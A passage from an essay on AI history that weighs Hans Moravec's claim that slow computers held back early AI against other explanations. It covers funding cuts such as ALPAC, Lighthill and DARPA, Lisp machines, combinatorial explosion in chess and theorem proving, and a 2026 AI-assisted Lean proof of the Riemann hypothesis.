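The same laboratory timed 22 Lisp systems to help decide what to buy. Its report calls speed "often crucial" to the laboratory's productivity, but says that once a machine is fast enough, the programming environment, compatibility and cost will almost always matter more. These researchers did not think of themselves as starved of computing power. Moravec would say that they had fitted their work to the machines they had. That is possible, but the report doesn't contain enough evidence to tell.

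The timings also suggest that the plateau was ending shortly before 1990. In the summer of 1988, a new Sun 4/260 ran a puzzle-solving test in 58 seconds. An older Sun 3/75 took 278 seconds with the same brand of Lisp and 697 seconds with another.

### What began to work after 1990

Once AI researchers were using personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars, they had little reason to buy cheaper ones, and each new generation ran their programs faster. By Moravec's figures, personal computers provided 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and more than 100 in 1997.

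Hans Moravec matched computer speeds to what vision programs could do. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line or a white spot in live video. At 10 MIPS it could follow a complicated patch of grey, as cruise missiles and the first self-driving vans did, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text began to work well when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognised continuous speech from any English speaker with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15 MIPS workstation with special circuits that added another 100 MIPS.

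Robots improved in the same order. Moravec wrote that research robots in the early 1990s, with 10 MIPS, could map a network of corridors as they drove through it. At 100 MIPS, the best could find their way around offices, sometimes for days, before their navigation failed. With 1,000 MIPS, his own program could build a detailed three-dimensional map, processing more than one camera view a second.

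The timing is the best evidence in the account that computing power set the pace of progress, but other things changed in the same years. In 1992 Moravec's group reorganised the calculation of three-dimensional maps so that it took a hundredth of the computation. Without that change, the program that ran at 1,000 MIPS in 2000 would have needed 100,000. This software improvement matched almost seven years of hardware progress at the pace of the 1990s. And Sphinx II had learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

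A fairer test would compare two fields with similar ideas, one of which had fast machines all along. Chess comes closest. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily during the decades when Moravec says the rest of AI stood still. He lists oil exploration and intelligence gathering as other exceptions, but their results were secret. Chess is not a representative case, however, because its programmers already knew how to turn speed into better play. Hanson objected that researchers in many other areas thought they lacked knowledge, not speed.

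### The typical computer or the best one

All of this concerns the computer an ordinary AI researcher used. Hanson's suggestion of firing most researchers to buy supercomputers for the rest applies if the pace of AI progress depends on that computer. If it depends instead on the best machine available to any AI researcher, he added, Moravec needed to show how fast the best machines were.

Some machines were clearly faster than one MIPS. The Foonly F1, a computer compatible with the PDP-10, reached 5 MIPS and was operational by 1980, according to SailDart (2020). At Carnegie Mellon, Bell and colleagues proposed a machine with 16 to 32 processors that would have exceeded 50 MIPS. In Gabriel's study, a Cray supercomputer running Lisp finished the TAK test in 0.04 seconds, twelve times as fast as Stanford's KL10, but it was only three to nine times as fast on three variants of the test. Crays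 were designed for arithmetic on long rows of numbers, so a vision program might have gained much more. For the symbolic programs that most AI researchers wrote, borrowing a supercomputer would have provided roughly two to four doublings of speed.

If the plateau is measured by the best machines, it was higher, perhaps 5 to 20 MIPS by the early 1980s. That is still several million times below Moravec's figure for the brain. The premise that the machines were far too weak holds either way, but it is unclear why so few people in AI tried to get the better ones.

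Moravec gave Hanson two reasons. The minor one was that McCarthy and others believed existing computers were fast enough and passed this belief on to generations of students. The major one was cost. Moravec said that all the money spent on AI over the decades, "the few millions", would not have bought a serious supercomputer or paid for its upkeep. This can't be literally true if AI laboratories were buying million-dollar machines in the 1970s, as he says elsewhere. Supercomputers were also scarce. Nearly all of them were at weapons laboratories or the National Security Agency, and even the national weather service had to use less powerful machines.

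Robotics groups also tried to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers. According to Moravec, it always took about five years to get the hardware and its software working, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. If their speed doubles every eighteen months, ordinary computers become ten times faster in five years, so a special machine had to start with more than a tenfold advantage to be worth the trouble.

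Moravec's main example was the Connection Machine, which Hanson had mentioned as a fast computer available to AI researchers before 1990. It linked thousands of very simple processors in a grid. Its manufacturer, Thinking Machines, supplied several 4,096-processor CM-2s to AI laboratories. Moravec spent a sabbatical at the company in 1992 and tried about half a dozen ways of running his mapping program on one. The program had to keep aligning a grid of sensor readings with the map's grid, and the processors spent so long passing data to each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the 20 MIPS workstation on his desk.

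This is one person's experience with one program, and it dates from after the plateau. Moravec said that other users had the same trouble and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories were hardly used. He also said that the machine was very good at problems that fitted its grid. His story still shows why a computer's advertised speed is a poor guide to the speed a researcher could get from it.

He also mentioned a workaround that weakens his case a little. He and many others had run learning programs on a few dozen networked workstations for weeks at a time over holidays. A program that could be split up this way had dozens of times the computing power of a single machine. The method didn't work for steering a robot, which needs answers immediately and throughout the year.

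### Moravec's model of pooling the money

When Hanson pressed him on whether he would really dismiss most AI researchers, Moravec first replied that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have multiplied each remaining site's computing power by a hundred. That would have put those sites about seven years ahead, but he thought the political fallout would have cut the field's funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that on Moravec's own logic the trade was still worthwhile, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each of them with ten times as much.

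Moravec's example of the thousand researchers, which he sent a few days later, assumes that a researcher and a standard computer each cost $100,000 a year. The computer starts at 100 MIPS. Computing power is proportional to cost, and the cost of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times the starting speed, so a standard computer gets there after about twenty annual doublings. If each researcher has *k* times the standard computer budget, human-level AI arrives log₂ *k* years earlier. The last column below, which is not in Moravec's version, multiplies the number of researchers by the years they have.

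| Researchers | Yearly computer budget for each | Enough power in year | Researcher-years of work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 | 140 |

Each halving of the staff brings the date forward by one year and removes more than half of the work done in the meantime. To do the same total work, the last ten researchers would each have to be about 140 times as productive as each of the original thousand. Moravec doubted so small a team partly because of the role of luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets". He also did not add the dismissed researchers' salaries to the computer budget. With ten researchers left, doing so would nearly double each one's computer budget again but gain only about another year.

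In the model, computing power grows in proportion to the money spent but exponentially with time, which explains why Moravec was so relaxed about the field's lack of money. When another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody should spend tens of millions of dollars on a supercomputer for AI, Moravec answered that it would take hundreds of millions and might bring the result forward by only a few years. He was happy to keep "hacking patiently" until about 2020.

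Hanson called the model a start. It gives the year in which the hardware is fast enough, but not whether the researchers will have finished their discoveries by then. To settle that, he said, Moravec would have to specify how many trials the work needs, what each one costs and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. A production function, as economists call it, would be even better. It would give the rate of successful trials for a given number of researchers and machine speed, which one could use to calculate the best division of money between people and computers. Hanson added that if a large workforce were as efficient per head as a small one, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

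The missing formula matters for explaining the past as well as for planning. When computing power doubles every year, about half of all the calculation done over twenty years takes place in the final year. If useful experiments need powerful machines, most of the early researchers' work was bound to achieve little, and the field would have lost almost nothing by waiting. If researchers can make many of the necessary discoveries on weak machines, a large staff is worth paying for from the start, as Moravec wanted. But then the thirty years at 1 MIPS should have produced many of those discoveries, and weak computers explain less of the stall.

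## Why funding collapsed while computers kept improving

Sponsors cut spending on AI several times between the mid-1960s and the early 1990s, while computing got cheaper almost every year. Weak machines could still have contributed to the cuts indirectly, by making programs disappointing. But the people who made or recommended the cuts rarely complained about slow computers. Sponsors can misunderstand why a program fails, so their stated reasons are better evidence of what they wanted than of what had gone wrong.

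### Translation, Edinburgh and the Pentagon

The first big cut hit machine translation. In 1964 the three American agencies that paid for it (the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation) had the National Academy of Sciences appoint the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), deals largely with whether the government needed machine translation. The committee found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on all its translation, and over ten years it had spent about $20 million trying to automate it.

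The committee's cost figures show how little the speed of the computer mattered. At the Air Force's translation centre, a computer translated Russian and people corrected the output, at a cost of about $36 per 1,000 words. Outside contractors charged the centre $33, and the government service with the 4,000 translators charged $16. Of the $36, which did not include the price of the equipment, 31% went on correcting the output, 40% on putting the final document together, and 11% on preparing the Russian text for the computer. The remaining 18% covered everything else, including running the computer, so a free and infinitely fast computer would have reduced the cost only to about $30.

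Faster computers might also have helped by running a better program whose output needed less correction, but nobody knew how to write one. Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT, told ALPAC that the necessary basic knowledge was missing and nobody could say how soon researchers would find it. He added that if fully automatic translation was possible at all, rapid advances in computers would make it economical. So the committee had heard about the growth of computing power, but Yngve expected it to solve the problem of cost, not that of getting a machine to understand what it was translating.

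ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, wanted research on language to continue. He proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, more than the average of about $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation. But Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. The damage spread beyond translation because, as Hutchins (1996) points out, most funded research on language processing at the time was devoted to full-scale translation.

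ALPAC may get too much of the blame. *ALPAC report*, an account by the translation company Pangeanic, notes that some American projects continued after 1966, including one at Wayne State University. The Air Force had also cut its support from $2 million in fiscal 1964 to $680,000 in 1965, before the committee published anything.

*Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains James Lighthill's review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, along with several replies. According to the overview that now introduces it, the AI group at Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC-10 (also called the PDP-10), the computer that most American AI researchers used. The council, which would have had to pay for it, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman asked Lighthill for an outsider's opinion.

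Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that was mainly robot building. He thought the first two had made fairly respectable progress, but that the bridge work had produced poor results and had no good justification. He mentioned computing power mainly to dismiss it. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) quotes his view that in theorem proving the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out any gain from faster computers.

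Other motives were probably more important. Agar found in Lighthill's papers that the council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost. Haigh goes further, writing in *Communications of the ACM* that the council commissioned the review specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. According to James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, other departments at Edinburgh resented the AI researchers' publicity and light teaching loads.

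The overview describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the council that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme began with a meeting in September 1982. In the meantime, anyone in Britain who wanted the standard American machine had to ask a council that had lost confidence in AI, so the lack of money probably caused the lack of computing power there, rather than the reverse.

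During the 1960s the US defence agency ARPA (later DARPA) gave a few favoured laboratories money without competitive review or fixed deliverables, and reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. In 1973 Congress, worried since the Vietnam War about the military's power over universities, barred the agency from funding work without a direct military use. This restriction applied to every science the agency supported, regardless of what computers the researchers had.

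DARPA was also annoyed with AI in particular. Moravec was the chief proponent of the compute-starvation account, but he did not use it to explain this winter. He told the writer Daniel Crevier that researchers had promised DARPA far too much and then felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, "so they promised more". Some people at the agency, he said, wanted to teach them a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

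Weak machines may have mattered more in speech recognition. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme that it hoped would produce a system able to obey a pilot's spoken commands. Carnegie Mellon's system understood English only if the speaker put the words in a particular order. DARPA complained about its performance and stopped the funding in the mid-1970s. Commercial systems later succeeded with techniques from the Carnegie Mellon group. The group's own later system, Sphinx II, performed better partly because it had much faster hardware, though it also had a large stock of recorded speech to learn from.

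Performance may not have been the only reason for the cut. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is a transcript of the 1984 panel discussion at which Drew McDermott described an AI winter. Ron Ohlander of DARPA told the audience that the agency had sacrificed the speech programme to newer interests and left most of its AI programme intact. He was not at DARPA when the cut was made and was relying on what colleagues had told him.

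### How bad the first winter was

Ohlander's remark fits Haigh's argument that the 1970s were not a winter. Haigh points out that the AI interest group's membership nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, while its parent computing society grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. About 1,000 people registered for the 1977 international AI conference, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became more common in books throughout the decade. He suggests that the cuts hit only a few elite laboratories, whose researchers and graduates later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

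His own figures also fit a less favourable explanation, that AI may simply have grown along with computer science. The interest group had about half as many members in 1969 as in 1973, so by 1978 it was between five and six times its 1969 size. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, a little over six times as many.

Haigh's membership figures also don't measure funding. Joining an interest group costs little, and Haigh gives no figures for research budgets over the period. The elite laboratories did the most expensive experiments, so a cut that few people noticed could still stop much of the work in robotics. Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM describes, for example, how Peter Hart, who had helped to invent a widely used search algorithm, turned to expert systems when ARPA's money for the robot project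 at the Stanford Research Institute ran out. The membership figures are also American, while the British loss of confidence is well documented.

As Haigh argues, the field as a whole probably kept growing, which fits Moravec's explanation of the 1 MIPS plateau better than a general collapse would. A research community that triples in size while its richest laboratories lose funding is very likely to buy many cheap computers instead of a few fast ones.

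### Lisp machines and the end of the expert-systems boom

Better computers helped cause part of the AI slump of the late 1980s. AI programmers in the United States preferred Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers because it constantly checks data types and frees unused memory. Two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations whose processors did much of this work in hardware.

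Lisp machines had only a small advantage in speed. In Gabriel's timings from the early 1980s, the Symbolics 3600 ran the TAK test 2.4 times as fast as a Sun workstation. If ordinary computers double in speed every eighteen months, they make up that difference in less than two years. Symbolics could have stayed ahead by improving its own processor at the same rate, but it had far fewer sales than Sun to pay for each new design. Meanwhile, other companies wrote good versions of Lisp for Sun's machines and for desktop computers. In 1987 the Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year.

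The companies failed because their customers could get the same computing power for less money. The collapse was a disaster for investors, but AI researchers who needed new machines were better off after it. This makes it harder to explain the winters by a shortage of computing power.

Companies that bought expert systems struggled to find and keep people who could maintain the rules, and a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold academic ideas, produced impressive prototypes and reached the market at about the same time through startups with university connections. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Their customers had the same generation of computers, so slow hardware can't fully explain why expert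 systems failed. The comparison isn't perfect, because a database is useful without any intelligence, and a computer too slow for an expert system may be fast enough for a database.

On the 1984 panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University had already criticised the idea that expert systems needed only "more of the same", with tens of thousands of rules on faster machines. He thought the difficult part was analysing what an expert knows, and that AI would be blamed when people without this skill failed. None of the other speakers named slow computers as a danger to the field either, though they had all come to discuss how it might collapse (McDermott and colleagues).

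### Two programmes that paid for hardware

Two government programmes of the 1980s come close to testing whether better hardware would rescue AI. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1983. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use once computers improved, much like Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed. To get those computers, DARPA paid for work on new chips and on supercomputers with many processors. It chose a self-driving land vehicle as one of its test cases.

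Work on speech recognition went well, but most of the other projects disappointed. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987, when the Reagan administration was also cutting budgets. DARPA's leaders still wanted faster computers after that, but no longer mainly for AI, and they moved the agency's computing research towards high-performance machines for numerical work.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which started in 1982, aimed to build parallel computers for logical inference and software that would let people use them in ordinary language. Its engineers built parallel machines, but the project did not achieve its original goals, and most Western evaluators consider it a failure or at least a poor return on the money. Because it relied on specialised hardware, it also faced the competition from ordinary computers that ruined the Lisp machine companies.

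These failures are strong evidence against the view that AI needed only somewhat better computers, but much weaker evidence against Moravec's view that the machines were at least a million times too slow. By his estimate, personal computers did not become fast enough to follow a road until about 1997, ten years after DARPA gave up on its vehicle. The parallel machines of the time were also slower in practice than their specifications suggested, as Moravec found with the Connection Machine. The vehicle work DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon became an important basis for later self-driving cars, much as Moravec would have expected.

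However, this defence makes his claim very hard to refute with evidence from the 1980s. Any failure can be attributed to insufficient speed by someone who believes the shortfall was a millionfold, or to missing ideas by someone who believes those were the problem. The programmes did show that a sponsor who agrees that weak hardware is the problem can still lose patience long before the hardware is good enough.

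The same programmes show that spending on AI depended little on its results. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of expert systems, campaigned very successfully to present the Japanese project as a threat, and warned that America could lose computing as it had lost television manufacturing. Britain responded to Japan with the £350 million Alvey programme, and Europe with ESPRIT. All this money arrived when AI researchers' computers had been at roughly 1 MIPS for years, and much of it disappeared as those computers were starting to improve.

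### How disappointment turns into cuts

The transcript in McDermott and colleagues doesn't support popular histories that credit Roger Schank of Yale and XCON designer John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon with predicting the second winter in 1984. These histories say the two described a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, sponsors make severe cuts, and serious research ends. In the transcript, Drew McDermott of Yale sketched the worst case, and he thought it unlikely.

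Schank expected the trouble to come from big companies, and he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". The companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training in AI, and he predicted that these groups would produce less than their employers expected. The companies' presidents would then complain to Defense Department officials above DARPA that they had spent millions and got nothing. He thought this could happen even if the methods were sound and only needed more years than anyone had planned for.

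John McDermott doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He argued that customers might be wrong about what AI programs can do, how much training their builders need, how many projects succeed or how often a finished system makes mistakes. In each case, they would become better informed, and a useful program would please them even if it fell short of their hopes. Members of the audience disagreed. One said that companies that trained their staff with a book and a tutorial did have high expectations, and that much of the big money was going to them.

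The pessimists were mostly right. In Haigh's account of the slump, companies found expert systems too expensive to maintain, and DARPA had its own disappointments and a tighter budget. Schank was right that disappointment would lead to cuts, but there is little evidence that they came about as he described, through angry company presidents telephoning the Pentagon.

Weak machines fit this mechanism because sponsors compare what they get with what researchers promised, and slow computers limit what they get. A millionfold shortfall in computing power takes decades to close, even at the rates of improvement Moravec gives. Sponsors will give up long before then unless someone has warned them how long it will take.

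Slow computers may also have encouraged unrealistic promises. A small machine can run an impressive demonstration on a chosen problem, and the audience assumes that solutions to harder problems will soon follow. ALPAC printed sentences from the 1954 translation demonstration next to recent translations of a Russian scientific article. The older sentences were more readable because the demonstration had deliberately used short, simple ones, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Faster computers would have exposed the gap between demonstration and real use sooner, though they might not have closed it.

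But the mechanism works just as well if programs disappoint for lack of ideas or data. A sponsor sees only that the translation is bad or that the vehicle doesn't drive. The winters are therefore very weak evidence about which explanation of the stall is right.

The timing of the funding cuts counts against them as an explanation of early AI's failures. Schank told the 1984 panel that someone at ARPA (by then DARPA) had complained to him of having more research money than researchers to spend it on. Vision and robotics were still progressing slowly then, and sped up only after much of the money had gone. Haigh's column *Between the Booms*, listed in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, finds a benefit in the second winter, because a loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ones. Cuts ended particular projects, such as the robot work that Hart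 had to leave, and in Britain they probably set the field back years, but they can't explain why progress was so slow when money was plentiful.

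## Whether faster machines could have overcome combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill also argued in his 1973 review that, because of the combinatorial explosion, even a much faster computer can search only slightly further. This is the strongest objection to Moravec's third premise, that weak machines, rather than a lack of ideas or data, held AI back. Searching slightly further turned out to be enough in chess, but not in theorem proving, where the big advances came only after programs had learned which steps were worth trying.

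### Lighthill's argument and the replies

Lighthill singled out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of AI's disappointments. In Lighthill and colleagues, he describes it as the explosive growth in the number of ways to group the items in a program's store of knowledge as the store gets larger. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, replying to him in the same volume, explained it in terms of paths. If a program has *n* alternatives at each step and a solution takes *r* steps, there are *nʳ* paths to search. With ten alternatives at each step, there are a million paths of six steps and a trillion of twelve.

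Lighthill applied the argument widely. SHRDLU needed a large computer and sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a table of blocks, and he expected combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending it to a much larger subject. He also thought the explosion explained why speech recognition programs could learn only tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Sphinx II showed he was wrong about speech two decades later, using better methods, more data and much faster hardware.

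Some of his evidence is really about slow computers. He listed limited computer power among the reasons researchers confined their robots to chessboards and coloured blocks. He also found it "most discouraging" how much computer time a robot needed to tell everyday objects apart. Moravec could have quoted both passages to support his own argument.

The usual remedy for the explosion was heuristics. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, gave the example of travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh via London. The rule isn't always right, but it saves the traveller from considering every route. Lighthill objected that such rules come from human experience, so a program that needs them depends on its programmer's intelligence. Sutherland thought this was beside the point, because learning how to put such knowledge into programs was one of the aims of the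 research. He admitted that nobody knew how to make a program create its own heuristics. He also said that nobody could yet tell whether heuristics would be enough for very large stores of knowledge, and called Lighthill's pessimism "almost an act of faith".

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy (1974) complained that Lighthill treated combinatorial explosion as a recent discovery. He wrote that AI researchers had known about it from the beginning, and that a heuristic normally meant a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. But his reply doesn't support Moravec, because McCarthy thought AI mainly needed better ways to represent knowledge in a program, not faster search.

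### How much further a faster machine can search

If a program has *b* choices at each step, looking *d* steps ahead means examining *bᵈ* sequences. A machine 10⁶ times faster can examine 10⁶ times as many sequences in the same time, which lets it look log(10⁶)/log(*b*) steps further ahead. This gain is the same however far ahead the slower machine could look.

| Choices at each step | Extra steps from a millionfold speed-up |
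|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 35 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 2 |

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A millionfold speed-up would therefore let a program that examines every legal move search about four moves further ahead, counting both players' moves.

Chess programs do better than this because they use alpha-beta pruning, which Donald Michie of Edinburgh included in a list of AI's methods in his reply to Lighthill. Suppose a program has calculated that its first move leads to an even position at worst. It then considers its second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that wins the queen. It can reject the second move without examining the other replies, because this reply already makes the move worse than the first. The program still chooses a move as good as the one a full search would find.

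Alpha-beta search saves the most work when the program examines the best moves first. In that ideal case, the number of final positions falls from *bᵈ* to about 2*b*^(*d*/2), as if there were only √*b* choices at each ply. In chess, *b* is about 35 and √*b* is about 5.9, so a millionfold speed-up adds nearly eight plies instead of four. A full search to eight plies covers about 2.3 trillion final positions, while an ideal alpha-beta search covers about 3 million. Pruning reduces the number of positions at that depth by a factor of about 750,000, almost as large as the shortfall in computing power Moravec complained of.

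In his 1976 essay, Moravec accepted that finding the best way to assemble a set of components usually takes time that grows exponentially with their number. He proposed building in stages instead. A design with 20 components and ten options for each has 10²⁰ possible forms. If the designer first works out five subassemblies of four components each, there are 10⁴ forms to consider for each subassembly, or 50,000 in total, plus the work of fitting the five together. The result will probably be larger and less efficient than the best possible design, but the designer can finish it. Moravec thought evolution had worked this way, building cells from proteins and organs from cells.

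Solving a problem in stages saves far more time than any plausible increase in machine speed, but the designer has to know where to divide the problem. McCarthy expected chess programs would probably also need to be able to divide problems this way before they could play like masters.

### Chess, where a few more steps were enough

McCarthy stood to lose a £250 bet if chess programs were no better than experienced amateurs by 1978. According to *Chess and Informatics*, the international master David Levy won the bet that year by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½. He lost one game, the first a computer had won against a master. In 1981 Cray Blitz, which ran on a Cray supercomputer, became the first program with a master's rating, and Ken Thompson's Belle soon followed. Both relied mainly on fast search and lacked the grasp of patterns and "chess ideas" that McCarthy had thought master-level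 play would require.

McCarthy's review of Lighthill's report suggests why speed worked in chess. Lighthill had credited the programs' modest success to the people who wrote the formula for scoring positions. McCarthy replied that the programs' mistakes usually came from failing to examine a line of play, not from misjudging the final position. He took this as a reason to choose lines more carefully, but a program on a faster machine can also examine more of them.

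In the late 1970s, Thompson measured the value of searching deeper by having versions of Belle play each other. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version. The usual estimate was that an extra ply added about 250 rating points, enough for the stronger side to score about 80%. Each ply multiplied the work by about 5.5, or two and a half doublings, so a doubling in speed was worth about 100 points. If that rate held, the twenty doublings in a millionfold speed-up would add 2,000 points, roughly the difference between a weak beginner and a grandmaster.

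In Thompson's chess experiments, the gains from searching deeper shrank above a rating of about 2,000 points. Heinz later had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself, at depths from 5 to 12 plies, and found diminishing returns with 95% statistical confidence. But programs still got stronger because computers were getting exponentially faster, which offset the exponential growth in computation needed to search deeper. If speed doubles every eighteen months, a program gains a ply about every four years without any change to its design.

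In the early 1980s Thompson estimated that a program could compete for the world title once it could search 12 or 13 plies. Deep Blue reached roughly that depth. At 200 million positions a second, it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, about the average time for a tournament move. With ideal pruning, that is enough to search 13 plies.

Deep Blue got its speed from many special chess chips working in parallel. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) puts each chip's speed at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second and describes speed as a secondary design goal. Hsu thought a newer chip could reach about 30 million, which might let a desktop computer beat the world champion.

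*A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) lists several ways that game programs of this kind also avoided wasted work. One is to search to one ply, then two, then three, using each result to decide which moves to examine first in the next search. This brings alpha-beta pruning closer to its ideal case. Programs also store results for positions they may reach again through a different order of moves, and they search some lines more deeply than others. Schaeffer puts Kasparov's speed at two positions a second. Deep Blue therefore needed to examine about a hundred million times as many positions to play at his level, which gives some idea of how well a strong player's knowledge narrows the choices.

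Chess suits fast search unusually well. The rules determine every legal move, and a program can get a rough idea of who is winning by counting the pieces, so a search that stops early is still useful. The program also only has to look further ahead than its opponent, not to the end of the game. Go is much less suitable. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so a millionfold speed-up lets a program search only two and a half plies deeper, or five with ideal pruning. Nobody found a simple count that worked nearly as well as counting chess pieces, either. Go programs did not beat the best professionals until 2016, after neural networks had learned to suggest moves and judge positions.

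### Theorem proving by blind search

In the 1960s, hopes for automatic theorem proving rested largely on resolution, a rule of inference that J. A. Robinson published in 1965. A resolution prover assumes the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction. At each step it takes two statements, one asserting something the other denies, removes that part from both and joins what remains. From "Socrates is a man" and "everything is either mortal or not a man", it derives "Socrates is mortal", which contradicts the assumption that he is not. No other rule is needed for statements in this form. If the theorem follows from the axioms, a prover that tries every combination will eventually find a proof.

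Theorem proving therefore had a brute-force solution of the kind Moravec said existed for most AI problems, but it could take almost any length of time, because each new statement can combine with all the old ones. Suppose a prover starts with 20 statements and one pair in ten can combine. After one round of trying every pair, it has 39 statements. After two it has 94, after three about 460, after four about 10,000 and after five more than 5 million. Finishing the sixth round in the time the fifth took would require a machine about 270,000 times faster, so Moravec's millionfold speed-up would add one round in this example.

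Real theorem provers discarded duplicate statements and followed rules about which pairs of statements to try first, but this usually only postponed the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill wrote that the explosion limited the practical use of ideas from logic, including resolution. He added that knowledge stored as a set of axioms, the form logicians prefer, is inconvenient for programs to consult.

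A prover that stops one step short of a proof has also gained little, because it is left with a huge collection of mostly irrelevant statements and no equivalent of counting the pieces in a board game to show how close it came. Faster machines did help in favourable cases, such as EQP's 1996 proof about an algebra with only three axioms. Ordinary mathematics is much harder for such a program, because a proof may draw on thousands of earlier theorems.

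### Proofs found by learned models

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line, which gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

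The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. They checked that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean.

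Alpöge worked with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the problem and steered the work towards a version where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Other proofs have needed much less guidance. In October OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results, and Torres notes that most came from a single prompt.

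Blind search could never have found a proof of 17 million lines. Even with only two choices for each line, a machine a million times faster would have got 20 lines further in the same time.

A learned model deals with the explosion by narrowing the choices. After training on a great deal of mathematics, it gives a few possible next steps a high probability, and the search concentrates on those. If it narrows 100 possible steps to three, the same number of trials reaches about four times as far, and a millionfold speed-up adds nearly 13 steps instead of three. Models can also divide a long proof into lemmas, smaller results that Lean checks separately, so a mistake in one need not invalidate the others. This is much like Moravec's building in stages, except that the model helps to decide where to divide the problem.

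Chess programmers narrowed the choices with handwritten rules. In the online discussion *what is the current slope of the curve*, one contributor estimates that newer ways of skipping unpromising moves had cut the effective number of choices at each ply from about six to about two. With that cut, a millionfold speed-up lets a program search about twenty plies deeper instead of fewer than eight, so better methods made fast computers more useful. The same contributor warns that programs that skip moves miss things. A learned model can likewise miss a proof if it gives the right step too low a probability.

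Narrowing the choices by learning takes a lot of computation, because a laboratory has to train the model and then run a large network for every suggestion. At one instruction per FLOP, a 1 MIPS computer would have needed about 300,000 years to train even the image classifier ResNet-152, which is far smaller than a modern language model, and then nearly three hours to label each picture. Even if Lighthill's contemporaries had known exactly how to train such a model, they would not have had the computing power to do it.

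### Where the objection applies

Lighthill's argument refutes the idea that faster machines would have made early AI's general-purpose search programs intelligent. It also counts heavily against Moravec's claim about known brute-force solutions. Theorem proving had a known brute-force solution, but a machine a million times faster would still have been far too slow for most interesting problems.

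The argument is much weaker against Moravec's own work. Finding the edges in a picture takes a roughly fixed number of instructions for each pixel, so a machine a million times faster can process a million times as many pixels. Later stages of vision can involve a combinatorial explosion, because a program has to decide which lines are the edges of objects and how they fit together. Sutherland described how programs of the time used knowledge of possible solid shapes to rule out most of the combinations. But much of the computation a robot needs to follow a road or map a corridor does not grow exponentially, and robots got better at these tasks as their computers got faster.

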